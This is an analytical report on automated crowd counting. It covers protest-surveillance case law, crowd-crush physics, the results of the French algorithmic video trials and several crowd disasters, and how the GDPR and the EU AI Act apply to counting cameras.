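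The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights to privacy and freedom of expression. It called the use of facial recognition against him highly intrusive, and said that using the technology to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect on expression and assembly. The court did not require statistical evidence that anyone had been deterred from protesting.

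In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that police had used facial recognition, although Russia had not admitted it. This was partly because police had no duty to record or disclose its use, so Glukhin could hardly have proved it. The ruling could help people who suspect that a counting camera does more than count, but a general suspicion would probably not be enough, since Glukhin could also point to a specific arrest that needed explaining. In the United States, such a complaint faces an earlier obstacle. *First Amendment Limitations on Public Disclosure of Protest Surveillance* explains that the Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) that a "subjective chill" gave no standing to sue.

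The Glukhin judgment is less useful to someone whom a system only counted. Glukhin protested alone, and the harm came from connecting his face to a name. A court would have to extend the reasoning considerably to find that an anonymous total had the same effect.

### Counts that protesters can use

Protesters often want to be counted, because turnout is part of their message and governments have reasons to misstate it. Xu's results suggest that people decide whether to protest partly by how many others they expect to join, so a false official figure could also affect turnout at the next march.

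In Brazil, the Monitor do Debate Político, a research group linked to the University of São Paulo and the research centre Cebrap, counts the crowds at left-wing and right-wing rallies. A drone photographs the whole crowd several times. The researchers choose the moment when the crowd is largest and select photos that cover the area without overlapping. A neural network called P2PNet marks each head it finds with a point, and the researchers add up the points. They report an average error of 12% in either direction for aerial images with more than 500 people.

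On 16 March 2025, supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro gathered on Copacabana beach in Rio de Janeiro. One group counted 18,300 people at the peak, with a 12% error that gives a range of about 16,100 to 20,500. Rio's military police had announced 400,000, almost 22 times as many. At four people per square metre, 400,000 people would fill 100,000 square metres, or about 14 football pitches.

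The 12% error is an average, so the error for a particular rally can be larger, and trees or umbrellas can hide people from a drone. The polling institute Datafolha estimated 30,000 for the same event, well outside the range. The drone count also covers a single moment, so it misses anyone who left early or arrived late and will be lower than total attendance. These differences matter when two rallies are close in size, but they do not make the police figure credible.

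A count like this would have been useful in Budapest in 2025, where estimates differed by up to 150,000 people. It needs only a few photographs from high up, not continuous monitoring, and the faces in them can be too small to recognise. If the researchers publish the images and the marked points, both the police and the organisers can check them. Before publishing, the researchers should make sure that nobody can zoom in far enough to identify a marcher.

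Marchers can't tell a university's drone from a police drone. Organisers can help by announcing beforehand which group is flying the drone, how high it will fly and what will happen to the pictures.

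## Does automated counting make crowds safer, and when does safety justify it?

Automated counting can warn staff that an area is getting dangerously full. In the French trials of 2024 and 2025, about nine in ten density alerts were correct. But staff on the Paris metro hardly ever needed to act on them, and there seems to be no well-documented case of such an alert preventing a crush. Whether safety justifies the cameras therefore depends heavily on the place and on who is available to respond.

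### How a crush develops

Fruin (1993), in *The causes and prevention of crowd disasters*, attributes virtually all crowd deaths to compressive asphyxia, in which pressure on the body stops a person from breathing. The pressure adds up from one body to the next as people lean and push. Fruin cites an Australian experiment in which five people pushing against a guardrail produced a force of 3,430 newtons, about the weight of 350 kilograms.

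People at the back of a crowd usually don't know that people at the front are being crushed. They can still move, so they keep pressing forward, and when the front rows collapse, it looks from behind as if the crowd is advancing. Fruin thought it was useless by then for stewards at the front to ask people not to push. Someone has to see the whole crowd and stop more people from joining it, and an overhead camera could provide that view.

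According to Fruin, a crowd becomes almost a fluid at about 7 people per square metre, and shock waves can lift people off their feet and carry them three metres or more. *Crowd problems and crowd safety*, a chapter of a doctoral thesis, notes that under international guidance the risk of crushing, falls and shock waves is already significant above 4 people per square metre.

These figures are harder to interpret than they look because people don't spread out evenly. *Crowd turbulence* (2007) reports that a crowd with an average density of 6 people per square metre can contain spots with 9 or more. In *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen found that the highest local densities were roughly twice the average. A zone that averages 5 people per square metre on a dashboard could therefore include a spot with 10.

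Helbing and his co-authors analysed video of the crush at Mina, near Mecca, on 12 January 2006, in which at least 346 pilgrims died. Once the local density passed 6 people per square metre, the flow fell to a third or less. Pilgrims then arrived faster than they could leave, so the area became even denser.

At 11:53 the smooth flow broke into stop-and-go waves, which travelled backwards through the crowd for more than 20 minutes. At 12:19 the movement became irregular and pushed people in all directions, which the researchers call crowd turbulence. Some people stumbled, and those behind them could not stop because the crowd was moving them too.

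Density alone did not show when this change would happen. The researchers proposed a different warning sign, which they call "pressure", although it is not a physical force:

pressure = density × variance of velocity

Turbulence began when this value passed 0.02 per second squared. At 6 people per square metre, that means velocities typically differ from the average by only about 6 centimetres a second. Software would have to measure these small differences in a packed crowd, where it already has the most trouble telling people apart. The critical value also depends on the size of the area used for each measurement, so an operator cannot simply copy it.

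*Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* (2012), on the crush at the 2010 Love Parade in Germany, similarly argues that deaths often result from the crowd's movement, not density alone. The exact danger point is still uncertain. *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025) treats when the risk becomes critical as a fundamental question, and explains that the mechanics change radically once people are in direct contact. An alarm at 5 people per square metre is a sensible precaution, but nobody has shown that densities just below that are safe.

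### How much warning do staff need?

Suppose a station hall of 200 square metres holds 600 people, or 3 per square metre, and 100 more people enter each minute than leave. Density reaches 5 people per square metre after four minutes and 7 after eight minutes. An alarm set at 5 gives staff four minutes before density reaches 7. If they need one minute to check the camera, one to decide and two to close the entrance, they have no time to spare, and people already on the escalators will keep arriving. An alarm set at 4 gives them six minutes but will go off more often when nothing is wrong.

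At Mina, the first stop-and-go waves appeared 26 minutes before the turbulence, which might have been enough time to hold back pilgrims further up the route. The researchers noticed the waves when they played the video at ten times normal speed, so a guard watching live could easily have missed them. This is a good reason to use software, which can compare the current flow with the flow five minutes earlier.

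A warning also has to reach someone who can use it. Fruin describes a 1991 crush on a staircase at the City University of New York that killed nine people. Police in the street could have seen the stairs, but they had not set up communications with the security staff inside. A hasty response can make things worse. At Hillsborough stadium in 1989, police opened gates to relieve the pressure outside, and the fans who came through surged into enclosed terraces.

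### How the French trials worked

Under a special law, French police and transport operators tested algorithmic video surveillance at large sporting, recreational and cultural events, including the Paris Olympics and Paralympics. The law also required an evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The committee included members of parliament, academics, lawyers and representatives of the organisations that used the software.

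Four organisations took part: the Paris police, the metro operator RATP, the national railway company SNCF and the town of Cannes. Between April and December 2024 they used about 800 cameras in about 70 places, at a cost of roughly €0.9 million. The first three used software from Wintics and Cannes used a product from Videtics, so most of the results come from a single product.

RATP and SNCF looked for people in forbidden areas, abandoned objects, crowd movements and high density. Each alert identified the camera and the type of event but did not mark what had triggered it in the image, so staff had to find it themselves. At RATP, which analysed footage from up to 300 cameras at a time, a team in a separate room checked each alert and passed the serious ones to the security control room.

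Calibration mattered a lot. For each camera, staff drew the zone to watch and set the threshold for an alert, then tested the settings on live images. RATP spent ten days on this before the Olympics, while Cannes had only four days before its film festival. The cameras had been calibrated in good weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics disrupted some functions so badly that operators temporarily switched some cameras off.

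The software sometimes struggled to count tightly packed people from cameras the police had mounted high up. It also worked less well with cameras very close to the crowd, because they did not show whole bodies.

The operators often set high density thresholds to avoid disturbing staff with false alerts. The Comité d'évaluation gives the example of an alert that required more than 10 people at more than 5 per square metre. Such an alert comes late, when the density is already above the level at which, according to guidance, the risk becomes significant. It can also go off for a small, harmless group, such as 11 passengers squeezed into two square metres beside a ticket machine.

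### What were the density alerts worth?

RATP recorded 346 density alerts during the Olympics, of which 305 (88%) were correct and 41 were false. Only one alert (0.3%) was operationally relevant.

| Operator and period | Density alerts | False alerts | Precision | Alerts that proved useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 | 88% | 1 |
| Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 | 90% | Between 25 and 55 |
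| SNCF, Olympics | 5 | 0 | 100% | No interventions |
| Cannes, film festival | 0 | 0 | Not measurable | None |

The gap between RATP's two percentages has several likely causes. Large numbers of police and station staff were already at the busy places during the Olympics. Some density alerts also pointed to minor problems, such as a broken ticket machine or an obstacle, which matter for running a station but are not dangerous. The committee thought staff on site would have reacted to a truly abnormal density without the software.

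Alerts from other functions were also rarely relevant. RATP found 11 of its 1,546 intrusion alerts relevant, or 0.7%, and 2 of its 193 alerts for abandoned objects, or 1%. But an intrusion can happen in an empty tunnel at night, where no staff would see it. SNCF's software detected a person on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord, whom police later arrested. This is a much better result than any from the density function, but it doesn't show whether counting crowds is useful.

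RATP gives a more favourable total of 62 operational interventions that started with an alert. The committee says that staff passed 62 cases to the security control room and that only some of them led to an intervention. In a footnote, it gives 14 such cases for the Olympics and 7 for the Paralympics, but it does not explain the difference. It also says that RATP halved its response time after an alert, which would be valuable in a real emergency.

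The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics, because officers were not yet used to the software. During the Paralympics they counted 431 detections, of which 401 concerned crowd density and 30 were of other kinds. The command room acted on 55 of the 431. The police did not say how many of those 55 concerned density, but the number must be between 25 and 55, or 6 to 14% of the density detections.

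That looks far better than RATP's 0.3%, but the two organisations probably used different standards. An "action" by the command room could be fairly minor. The committee attributes only one police intervention on the ground to the software, and that was for an intrusion.

SNCF's perfect score is based on five gatherings at station entrances. Software that was right 55% of the time would get all five right about once in 20 attempts, so the score is weak evidence of how the system would perform over a year. SNCF judged the security benefit of density detection to be minor, though it saw potential for managing passenger flows.

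In Cannes, there were no density alerts at the film festival because of the high threshold. Other functions produced 37,194 alarms in 13 days, or about two a minute, with one municipal police officer per shift to handle them. Officers processed 25,639 of the alarms, and none required intervention. The town changed the settings for later events and had far fewer useless alerts.

### What did the software miss?

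Dangerous situations that produce no alert matter at least as much for safety as false alerts, but the trials rarely measured them. Finding them requires people to watch the same video and compare what they see with the alerts. The committee asked several times for checks on samples of video, but only some operators made any, and only occasionally. The Paris police ran no systematic test.

SNCF compared its incident reports with the alerts and found no missed events of the kinds it was looking for on the cameras in the trial. However, it also examined the disruption at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024 and found that none of the cameras set up to measure density could have detected overcrowding there, given their fields of view. A system can have no recorded misses because its cameras do not cover the place where the crowd forms.

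A high threshold makes this problem worse. Suppose 20 dangerous situations occur and the software reports only five of them, with no false alerts. Its precision is 100%, but it has missed three-quarters of the dangerous situations.

Crowd-movement detection could not be judged. RATP set the speed threshold so high that it received no alerts during the Olympics and only one before them, at a Taylor Swift concert. SNCF and the Paris police each reported two detections, and Cannes had none at its festival. SNCF found that the software could mistake people calmly walking in the same direction for a sudden surge. The evaluation lists crowd movement among the functions that worked satisfactorily but then calls the results uncertain, which seems more accurate.

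The committee had wanted staff to stage events such as intrusions and abandoned bags. Nobody can safely stage a crush, but volunteers could stand at known densities of up to 3 or 4 people per square metre. This would at least show how much each camera undercounts before crowding becomes dangerous.

### Why do operators still want the software?

Almost all the RATP and SNCF staff who spoke to the committee wanted to keep the system permanently. In an internal SNCF survey, five of the six video operators wanted the trials to continue. Police officers were less sure, and one said it was perhaps the future but not the present. Officers in Cannes found the first trial discouraging but were satisfied with the later ones.

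This support deserves some weight, because the staff know how hard it is to watch thousands of cameras. SNCF has about 70,000, including those on trains, and only a few dozen video operators. An alert that directs an operator to the right screen may help even if nobody then has to go to the platform. For this reason, the Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025) warns against judging the software by interventions alone. It concludes that the results are too limited to justify making the system permanent or abandoning it, and favours a longer trial.

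But staff can like a tool that has little effect on safety, and the operators did not compare similar stations with and without the software. Many staff also wanted the software to do more, so their enthusiasm is partly for functions that would intrude much more than counting. RATP staff suggested detecting fights and following individuals without biometrics, and one wanted to find unlicensed street sellers. SNCF's video operators were interested in searching for people automatically in real time. Some police officers thought the software might help with public order, for example when a demonstration suddenly changes direction.

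### The Kumbh Mela crush of 2025

The Maha Kumbh Mela in Prayagraj, India, is a Hindu festival that draws hundreds of millions of visits over about six weeks. For the 2025 festival, the authorities installed around 2,700 cameras, more than 300 of them with AI, and connected them to a command centre. The system was supposed to estimate crowd density and warn staff of dangerous surges.

In the early hours of 29 January, the most important bathing day, pilgrims broke through barricades near where the Ganges and Yamuna meet. They trampled people sleeping or waiting on the bank. Officials initially reported 30 deaths, but a BBC investigation later found evidence of at least 82 in crushes that day.

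The authorities had at least some warning. Indian media published a video in which, shortly before the crush, a senior official with a loudspeaker urged pilgrims to get up and bathe because a stampede was possible. It does not seem to be publicly known whether the software sent any alert, or whether a density alert prompted him.

If the cameras missed the surge, the operators need better detection, but if the command centre received an alert and could not get officers through the crowd, more cameras would not have helped. The authorities could settle much of this by publishing that night's alert log, including when staff responded.

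After the crush, officials banned vehicles from the festival area, cancelled VIP passes and introduced one-way routes. None of these measures depends on AI, and officials could have introduced them all beforehand. So the disaster seems to have resulted more from poor planning and response than from a lack of information, although a technical failure cannot be ruled out because the log is missing.

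### Itaewon and Seoul's new cameras

On 29 October 2022, Halloween crowds filled the Itaewon nightlife district of Seoul. According to *Unraveling the causes of the Seoul Halloween crowd-crush disaster*, people from two streets met in a sloping alley that averaged less than 4 metres wide and quickly became a bottleneck. The crush killed 159 people.

The first emergency call came at 6:34 pm, almost four hours before the fatal crush, from someone who feared that people could be crushed to death. Police received 11 such calls and sent officers to the scene for only four of them. A police investigation concluded in January 2023 that the authorities had failed to prepare for the crowd and to respond properly. In 2024 a court sentenced the former head of the local police station to three years in prison and acquitted the head of the district government.

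Here the police had clear information and far more time than a density alarm would normally give, but the information came in separate calls. A map of rising density, visible to the police, the fire service and the city at once, might have been harder to dismiss than a worried caller. *Reviewing stakeholders during the Itaewon Halloween crowd crush, Korea 2022* lists emergency plans, the effects of the pandemic and people's mentality among the many factors in crowd crushes, few of which a camera can change.

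Seoul then announced plans for about 900 cameras that estimate crowd density, to cover some 70 busy areas by the end of 2023. They are supposed to alert the district, the city, the police and the fire service at the same time. This addresses a weakness from 2022, when the agencies depended on one another to pass on warnings.

Itaewon has not had another Halloween disaster like the one in 2022, but that can't be credited to the cameras alone, because the authorities have also sent many more officers, put up barriers and made people walk one way through narrow streets. Those measures alone would probably have prevented the 2022 crush. The cameras could still help officers decide when to close a street, especially on a night when nobody expects a large crowd.

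### Has an alert ever prevented a crush?

The French evaluation does not report a case in which automated counting prevented a crush. Such a case would be hard to document, because even if staff close an entrance after an alert and everyone gets home safely, the crowd might have thinned out anyway. Convincing evidence would need to show rising density, an alert, an action that staff took because of it, and a fall in density soon afterwards.

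The closest example of automated counting making a crowd safer may be the Hajj after the 2006 crush. Helbing and colleagues report that their findings led to organisational changes, which they credit with making the next year's pilgrimage safe. However, they studied recorded video to help planners redesign the event, and did not use a live alarm. One safe year is also weak evidence, because a crush on another route at Mina killed more than 700 people in 2015, according to the official toll.

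Studying recordings may nevertheless be one of the best uses of crowd analysis. With a few days of footage, planners can find a bottleneck and widen it before the next event, without monitoring everyone permanently.

### Do the errors affect some people more than others?

The Comité d'évaluation found no discriminatory use of the software in the French trials, and the operators denied any bias. But the committee published no error rates for different groups, so its report doesn't show whether the software counted children, wheelchair users or people in religious dress as reliably as everyone else.

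It is worth checking whether the software is less accurate for some groups than for others. Adults can hide children from a camera, so the software may undercount a crowd with many families. Similar clothing can have the same effect, as AlYabis and colleagues found with pilgrims on the Hajj. The French software sometimes mistook seated or motionless people, notably homeless people, for abandoned objects. Any difference in accuracy could matter more in large crowds, since Farazi and colleagues found that their model's error grew faster than the crowd above 1,000 people.

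Even a perfectly accurate count would not protect everyone equally. Helbing and colleagues multiplied their densities by 0.7 to match an older curve of walking speeds, and attributed the mismatch to differences in body size between countries. With that adjustment, 7 people per square metre at Mina corresponds to about 5 in the older data. Winter coats, rucksacks and wheelchairs also take up room, so a crowd with many of them will run out of space at a lower count. An operator that uses the same threshold everywhere will give some crowds less warning.

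The choice of location can also be unfair. According to *AI4Citizens Use Case Description and Analysis*, from the UN crime and justice institute UNICRI, cameras in wealthy districts may give residents there more protection, while cameras in poor districts may lead to residents being treated as likely offenders. The report concerns a research prototype that masks people in video and looks for unusual events, but the point applies to counting too. France's rights ombudsman gave the committee a similar example, in which police use the software to locate groups of people standing around in working-class neighbourhoods.

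Operators can test for unequal errors without recording the ethnicity or health of passers-by. They could pay people of different heights, some with wheelchairs, prams or loose clothing, to walk through a closed station and then compare the counts. This would cost little compared with the system itself.

### Is it proportionate on a metro platform?

Courts and regulators often judge measures like these with a four-part proportionality test. The measure must serve a legitimate aim, be suited to that aim, and be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work about as well. The harm it does to people's rights must also not outweigh its benefits.

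Suppose a metro operator wants to install density alerts on a platform beside a stadium and expects results like RATP's. Preventing a crush is clearly a legitimate aim, but it would not justify using the system to catch fare dodgers or measure the audience for advertisements.

**Suitability.** Staff can take the alerts seriously because their precision is 88%. At RATP's rate of 346 alerts in 20 days across its network, they would check about 17 a day. If each check took a minute, they would spend nearly six hours finding one relevant alert. That is tolerable because crushes are rare and a useful alarm may go years without sounding. The greater weakness is that RATP's figures don't show how many dangerous situations the software missed. The system probably passes this part if staff can close the entrance within a few minutes, but it fails if they can't.

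The financial cost would not rule out automated counting. RATP's share of the trial came to about €0.38 million for all four kinds of event. If preventing a death is worth €3 million, the trial would have paid for itself with a one-in-eight chance of preventing one. But there is no evidence for estimating the real chance, and this calculation leaves out the loss of privacy.

**Necessity.** This is the hardest part for the operator, because it has several other ways to prevent overcrowding.

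| Measure | Main advantage | Main weakness | Data on passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewards | Can see distress and act at once | Cannot see the whole platform | None need be stored |
| Barriers and one-way routes | Limit how fast people arrive | Can trap people or move the queue elsewhere | None |
| Ticket limits and timed entry | Prevent excessive crowds before they form | Hard to apply to commuters | Booking records |
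| Depth sensors | Count continuously without ordinary pictures | Need new equipment, and show staff less | Shapes and totals |
| Software on existing cameras | Covers many places and lets staff check the scene | Can miss people in dense crowds | Images of everyone in view |

Fruin thought that organisers could prevent most major crowd disasters with simple crowd management, which includes working out beforehand how many people each door and staircase can handle. This is realistic at a station near a stadium, because the operator knows when matches end and roughly how many fans will come. Staff can hold fans behind barriers outside the station and let in one trainload at a time, with stewards on the platform to say when to stop. If these measures are enough for a few predictable evenings a year, the camera software is hard to justify.

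A large interchange is different, since a broken-down train can fill several platforms within minutes on any weekday. Stewards can't be everywhere, and the operator can't sell timed tickets to commuters. Continuous counting would help here. The operator should first try depth sensors, or cameras whose resolution is too low to recognise a face. It could use ordinary cameras where these don't work, for example under a ceiling too low for a sensor to cover the platform.

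UNICRI recommends using only as many cameras as the purpose requires, and treats their number and location as important for judging proportionality. An operator would need to show that each platform has a crowding problem, and could not justify cameras at every station by pointing to the worst one.

The balance between safety and privacy depends mostly on what the system keeps. During the French trials, SNCF's analysis software deleted its processed images immediately and passed on only the camera, date, time and type of event. Staff then checked the scene on the ordinary video system. RATP kept 24 hours of video in its separate trial system so that staff could check alerts. Both arrangements supported density alerts, so such alerts do not seem to need their own video archive.

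The committee found no sign that the trials had either deterred people from travelling or encouraged them to travel. This finding slightly favours the operator, but people going to the Olympics had less reason to worry about cameras than people going to a protest.

On RATP's figures, a trial of density alerts at a few crowded interchanges would be proportionate if the system kept no video of its own and staff were ready to respond. Permanent use across the network would not be, because one relevant alert in 346 is too little benefit to justify continuously analysing everyone who passes, particularly when the operator doesn't know what the software missed.

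## What do European data protection law and the EU AI Act require?

A city that counts people from live video has to follow EU data protection law even if it deletes every image within a fraction of a second. The EU AI Act adds very little to these obligations for plain counting, but much more if the software identifies people or infers traits such as their religion. Once the system has produced an anonymous total, neither law does much to control how the city uses it.

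### Is a briefly held image personal data?

AMAT, a transport agency owned by the city of Milan, set up two street cameras to count pedestrians, bicycles, scooters and motor vehicles. In normal operation, its software processed each frame in a twentieth of a second, and staff saw only 15-minute totals. AMAT argued that this involved no personal data because the software treated a person as a simple shape and immediately turned the shape into a number.

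Italy's data protection authority rejected the argument that the GDPR doesn't apply if software quickly turns images into counts and deletes them, in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). The software has to receive the unaltered image before it can produce a number, and it doesn't matter how briefly it does so or whether a human ever looks. A face is personal data even if the operator can't identify the person, because someone else might be able to, for instance with pictures from social media. The CNIL had reached the same conclusion in its 2022 position on augmented cameras. Fast deletion does still reduce the risk to people.

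This makes sense because if brief analysis fell outside the law, live facial recognition that deletes unmatched faces would largely fall outside it too.

The GDPR may not apply to some sensors because nobody could identify a person from what they record. Under the EDPB's guidelines on video devices, for example, the GDPR covers footage filmed from a high altitude only if someone can link it to a specific person. A ceiling sensor that records only rough shapes might fall outside the GDPR too, so operators have a legal as well as a practical reason to try one first.

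### Does the GDPR or the Law Enforcement Directive apply?

The GDPR covers most counting by cities, transport operators and shops. A separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers police and similar authorities when they use personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, which includes guarding against threats to public security. Which law applies depends on both the organisation and its purpose. The directive applies when police watch a square for fights, while the GDPR applies when the traffic department uses the same camera to count pedestrians and time the traffic lights.

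It is harder to tell whether the directive or the GDPR applies when police count people only to prevent a crush, since a crush is dangerous but not usually a crime. The directive's explanatory notes mention police work at demonstrations and major sporting events, but place other tasks that a country gives its police under the GDPR. The applicable law may therefore differ between countries.

People in a monitored public space have different rights depending on whether the GDPR or the Law Enforcement Directive applies. The directive gives them no general right to object, and police can withhold information that would harm an investigation. But police cannot use legitimate interest as a legal basis. They need a law that sets out what they may do with the data and why, and their automated systems must log who consults or discloses it. In 2022 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, concluded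 that French police had no such law for software that detects offences in camera images. France later passed a special law for certain events.

### What legal basis can the city use?

Under the GDPR, a city will normally justify crowd counting as a public task, which must have a basis in EU or national law. Public authorities may not rely on legitimate interest for their official work. A private company can do so if the counting is necessary for its purpose and the interests of the people being counted do not outweigh that purpose.

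In Milan, the authority first alleged that AMAT had no legal basis. It dropped the allegation because AMAT is legally a private company, even though the city owns it, and because European regulators were still working out their guidance on legitimate interest. It is slightly odd that the city would have needed a law to run the same two cameras itself, while its subsidiary could weigh its own interests against those of the people filmed. A city without a suitable law therefore has a reason to have a company run the cameras.

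Counting people at a march can involve the GDPR's stricter rules for data that reveal political opinions. The EDPB considers that images of identifiable people at a political event or a strike can fall under these rules if the operator uses the images to deduce those opinions. Software that counts heads and deletes the frame does not do this, but officers could be doing so if they later search a recording for known activists.

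### Trento's research projects

The city of Trento, in northern Italy, ran its cameras itself and could not show a legal basis. It took part in two EU-funded research projects, MARVEL and PROTECTOR, which developed technology to detect crime in urban areas. ANCE's *Garante; NO all’intelligenza artificiale che viola la privacy* (2024) explains that for MARVEL, the city reused video from its existing urban security cameras and added microphones. PROTECTOR concerned the protection of places of worship. Between them, the projects also used data from social networks.

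The Italian authority declared both projects unlawful on 11 January 2024, in a forty-page decision discussed in Caso's *Verso una città smart e dispotica?* (2024). The authority applied the GDPR even though the technology was meant for detecting crime, because the city was doing research, not policing. According to Digital Watch's *Italian municipality fined €50,000 for data privacy breach in AI use*, the authority found that the city had no legal justification for processing the data, had shared it unlawfully with third parties and had not anonymised it well enough. Statewatch's *Italy* reports that a third project escaped a penalty because it had not yet processed any data.

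Trento did far more than count people. Street microphones can pick up whole conversations, which aren't needed for counting, so the decision doesn't imply that counting is unlawful. It is still a warning to any city that plans to run counting software on its existing security cameras, because the legal basis for the cameras may not cover the new use.

### Does the city need an impact assessment?

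The GDPR requires an operator to assess the impact on people before starting any processing that is likely to put their rights at high risk, such as large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area. The operator must describe the system, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and choose safeguards. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the operator must consult the regulator before processing begins.

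A city should assume it needs an assessment even for a small system. AMAT had only two cameras, but the authority still found a breach because AMAT could not prove that it had written its assessment before it began filming. The main evidence was the creation date of a file on the data protection officer's computer.

The data protection officer had also written the assessment and signed the later version. A data protection officer is supposed to give independent advice on the operator's assessment, which is impossible for its author. The authority treated this as a conflict of interest, although the officer was not a manager and had a separate budget.

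AMAT's signs were inaccurate too. They told passers-by that the system anonymised the data automatically, and a later version added that it deleted images in real time. But during calibration, AMAT kept blurred video for a week and some clips for the whole project. Garante Privacy fined AMAT €9,000 for all of these breaches, about 0.07% of its €12 million annual turnover. The regulator considered them minor, partly because AMAT had recorded only 150 hours of video and had processed no biometric data.

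### When does the output become anonymous?

The authority objected to AMAT's claim that the blurred video was anonymous, but not to AMAT's quarter-hour totals. AMAT had recorded the video to compare the software's counts with manual ones. A program blurred faces and number plates within 15 to 20 minutes, and AMAT then deleted the original.

People who know someone can often recognise them without seeing their face. The authority listed build, clothing and position in the scene as clues, along with the camera's location, for instance outside a school or a doctor's surgery. A news report about an incident in the street could also help identify someone in the video. AMAT replied that it could not cover whole bodies, because the software learns to detect pedestrians from their shape. The authority considered this irrelevant to whether the data were personal.

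This makes testing difficult for operators, because the best way to find out how many people a counter misses is to check it against video. They can still use video lawfully, but they have to treat it as personal data, tell people about it and delete it on time. Testing with paid volunteers in a closed station would avoid most of the problem.

European regulators test whether data are anonymous by asking whether anyone could use them to single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer something about that person. A single count of 110 people on a platform passes easily, but months of hourly totals from a village station where one man always catches the 5:10 may not, because they could single him out.

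Regulators and courts disagree about how hard a regulator should look for ways to identify people. The GDPR refers to the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. The Italian authority went further and relied partly on the "abstract" possibility of following a person between cameras, although AMAT had only two cameras and said it could not track anyone between them. A Dutch court asked a regulator for much firmer proof.

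### Enschede's Wi-Fi counters

From September 2017, the Dutch city of Enschede paid a contractor to count visitors to its centre with Wi-Fi sensors, eleven of them in local shops, to find out whether its investments there were attracting people. Each sensor picked up the MAC addresses of phones with Wi-Fi on within 20 to 30 metres. Software replaced each address with a code, but each phone kept the same code from sensor to sensor. The records showed when a phone arrived and left, to the second, and the contractor's long-term table covered six to seven months. The city received only estimates of visitor numbers.

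The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the city €600,000 for processing personal data without a legal basis (*Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete*, 2021). It estimated that the system had recorded about 1.8 million devices between May 2018 and April 2020. From January 2019 the contractor also cut off part of each code, but the authority still found clear patterns in the records that could reveal where someone lived or worked, or that they had visited a clinic.

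According to the decision, the contractor's staff could have identified people by standing near a sensor at a quiet moment, or watching through a camera, and seeing who walked past as a new code appeared. They could also have looked for a phone that moved from sensor to sensor between four and five every night, and gone there to see whose it was.

The authority found no evidence that anyone had used the data to track people. But Pinsent Masons explains that it considered the possibility itself a serious breach, because measuring crowds did not require data that could be used for tracking. A city spokesperson told the reporter Wray (2021) that the city only counted people and did not follow them.

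The Overijssel district court annulled the fine on 2 February 2024. The court found that the authority had not adequately investigated or proved that staff of the city or its contractor could plausibly identify people from the shortened codes, according to BarentsKrans' *Data Privacy nieuwsbrief februari 2024* (2024). Computable reported that the sensor supplier's chief executive took the ruling as proof that the sensors met strict privacy standards.

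The authority then lost its appeal for a different reason. It now argued that the city had directly identified people by counting unique visitors, since this requires a system to tell each visitor apart from all the others. In 2021 it had written that these people were identifiable but not yet identified. On 29 July 2026 the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, refused to consider the new argument because the authority could have made it when it imposed the fine. The authority had not otherwise challenged the district court's reasoning, so the annulment stood.

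Gemeente.nu's *Raad van State* (2026) reported that the Council of State agreed with the district court. The narrower summary in Rechtspraak's *Jurisprudentienieuwsbrief Bestuursrecht* (2026) makes clear that the Council did not test the argument about unique visitors. Enschede does not have to pay, but other cities cannot safely conclude that this kind of counting is outside the GDPR.

The unanswered question also affects camera systems that count distinct visitors over a day, because they have to keep some information about each person. But under the EDPB's guidelines, an operator that stores face templates to detect people who return or appear in another area is uniquely identifying them, so the strict rules on biometric data apply from the start. The Twente system, which matches faces between cameras without storing the pictures, would probably have to meet those rules despite its encryption.

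In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data so that information would not count as such for an organisation that has no realistic way of identifying the person. This would have helped operators in Enschede's position more than those with cameras. The wider package of GDPR amendments was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

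### How does the AI Act treat counting?

The AI Act bans some uses of AI, places detailed duties on those it classes as high-risk, and mostly does not regulate the rest. Its rules on cameras depend heavily on the term "biometric data". The GDPR defines this as data that come from technical processing of someone's bodily or behavioural traits and that allow or confirm their unique identification. The AI Act's definition leaves out the identification condition, so a computer-generated description of a person's build or walk could be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

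That broad definition does not bring in plain counting, because the relevant rules also require the system to have a particular purpose:

- Remote biometric identification means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database.
- Biometric categorisation means assigning people to categories on the basis of their biometric data. There is an exception for some minor features of commercial services.
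- Emotion recognition means inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data.

A program that produces a density map does none of these. It estimates how many people are in the picture without establishing who they are, what they are like or how they feel. The consequences change if the operator adds functions:

| What the software does in a public place | Treatment under the AI Act |
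|---|---|
| Counts people or measures density and flow | Neither banned nor high-risk in most cases |
| Identifies people in real time for law enforcement | Banned, with limited exceptions such as searching for abduction victims |
| Identifies people from a database in other situations | High-risk |
| Uses biometric data to infer an individual's race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation | Banned |
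| Sorts people by other sensitive or protected traits, using biometric data | High-risk |
| Infers emotions or intentions from biometric data | High-risk, and banned at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons |

Crowd monitoring could still be high-risk under rules unrelated to biometrics. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that dispatch emergency services or decide their priorities. Software that ranks crowded streets and sends ambulances to the worst one first would probably qualify, while an alert that prompts station staff to check a screen seems not to. The list also includes safety components used to manage road traffic, which might cover a counter that automatically closes a street to cars when pedestrians fill it. That entry does not mention railways, so a similar counter on a metro platform would not qualify under it.

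### What if the system tracks people or infers traits?

Following an unnamed person within one camera's view does not seem to be biometric identification, because the software only links positions over a few seconds. It is less clear whether matching strangers between cameras counts. A supplier could argue that its software never establishes anyone's identity. A critic could reply that the stored templates, which are lists of numbers describing each person, are a reference database, and that picking out the same person again is a form of identification even without a name. Much may also depend on what the templates describe, since one that mostly captures a red coat contains little information about the wearer's body.

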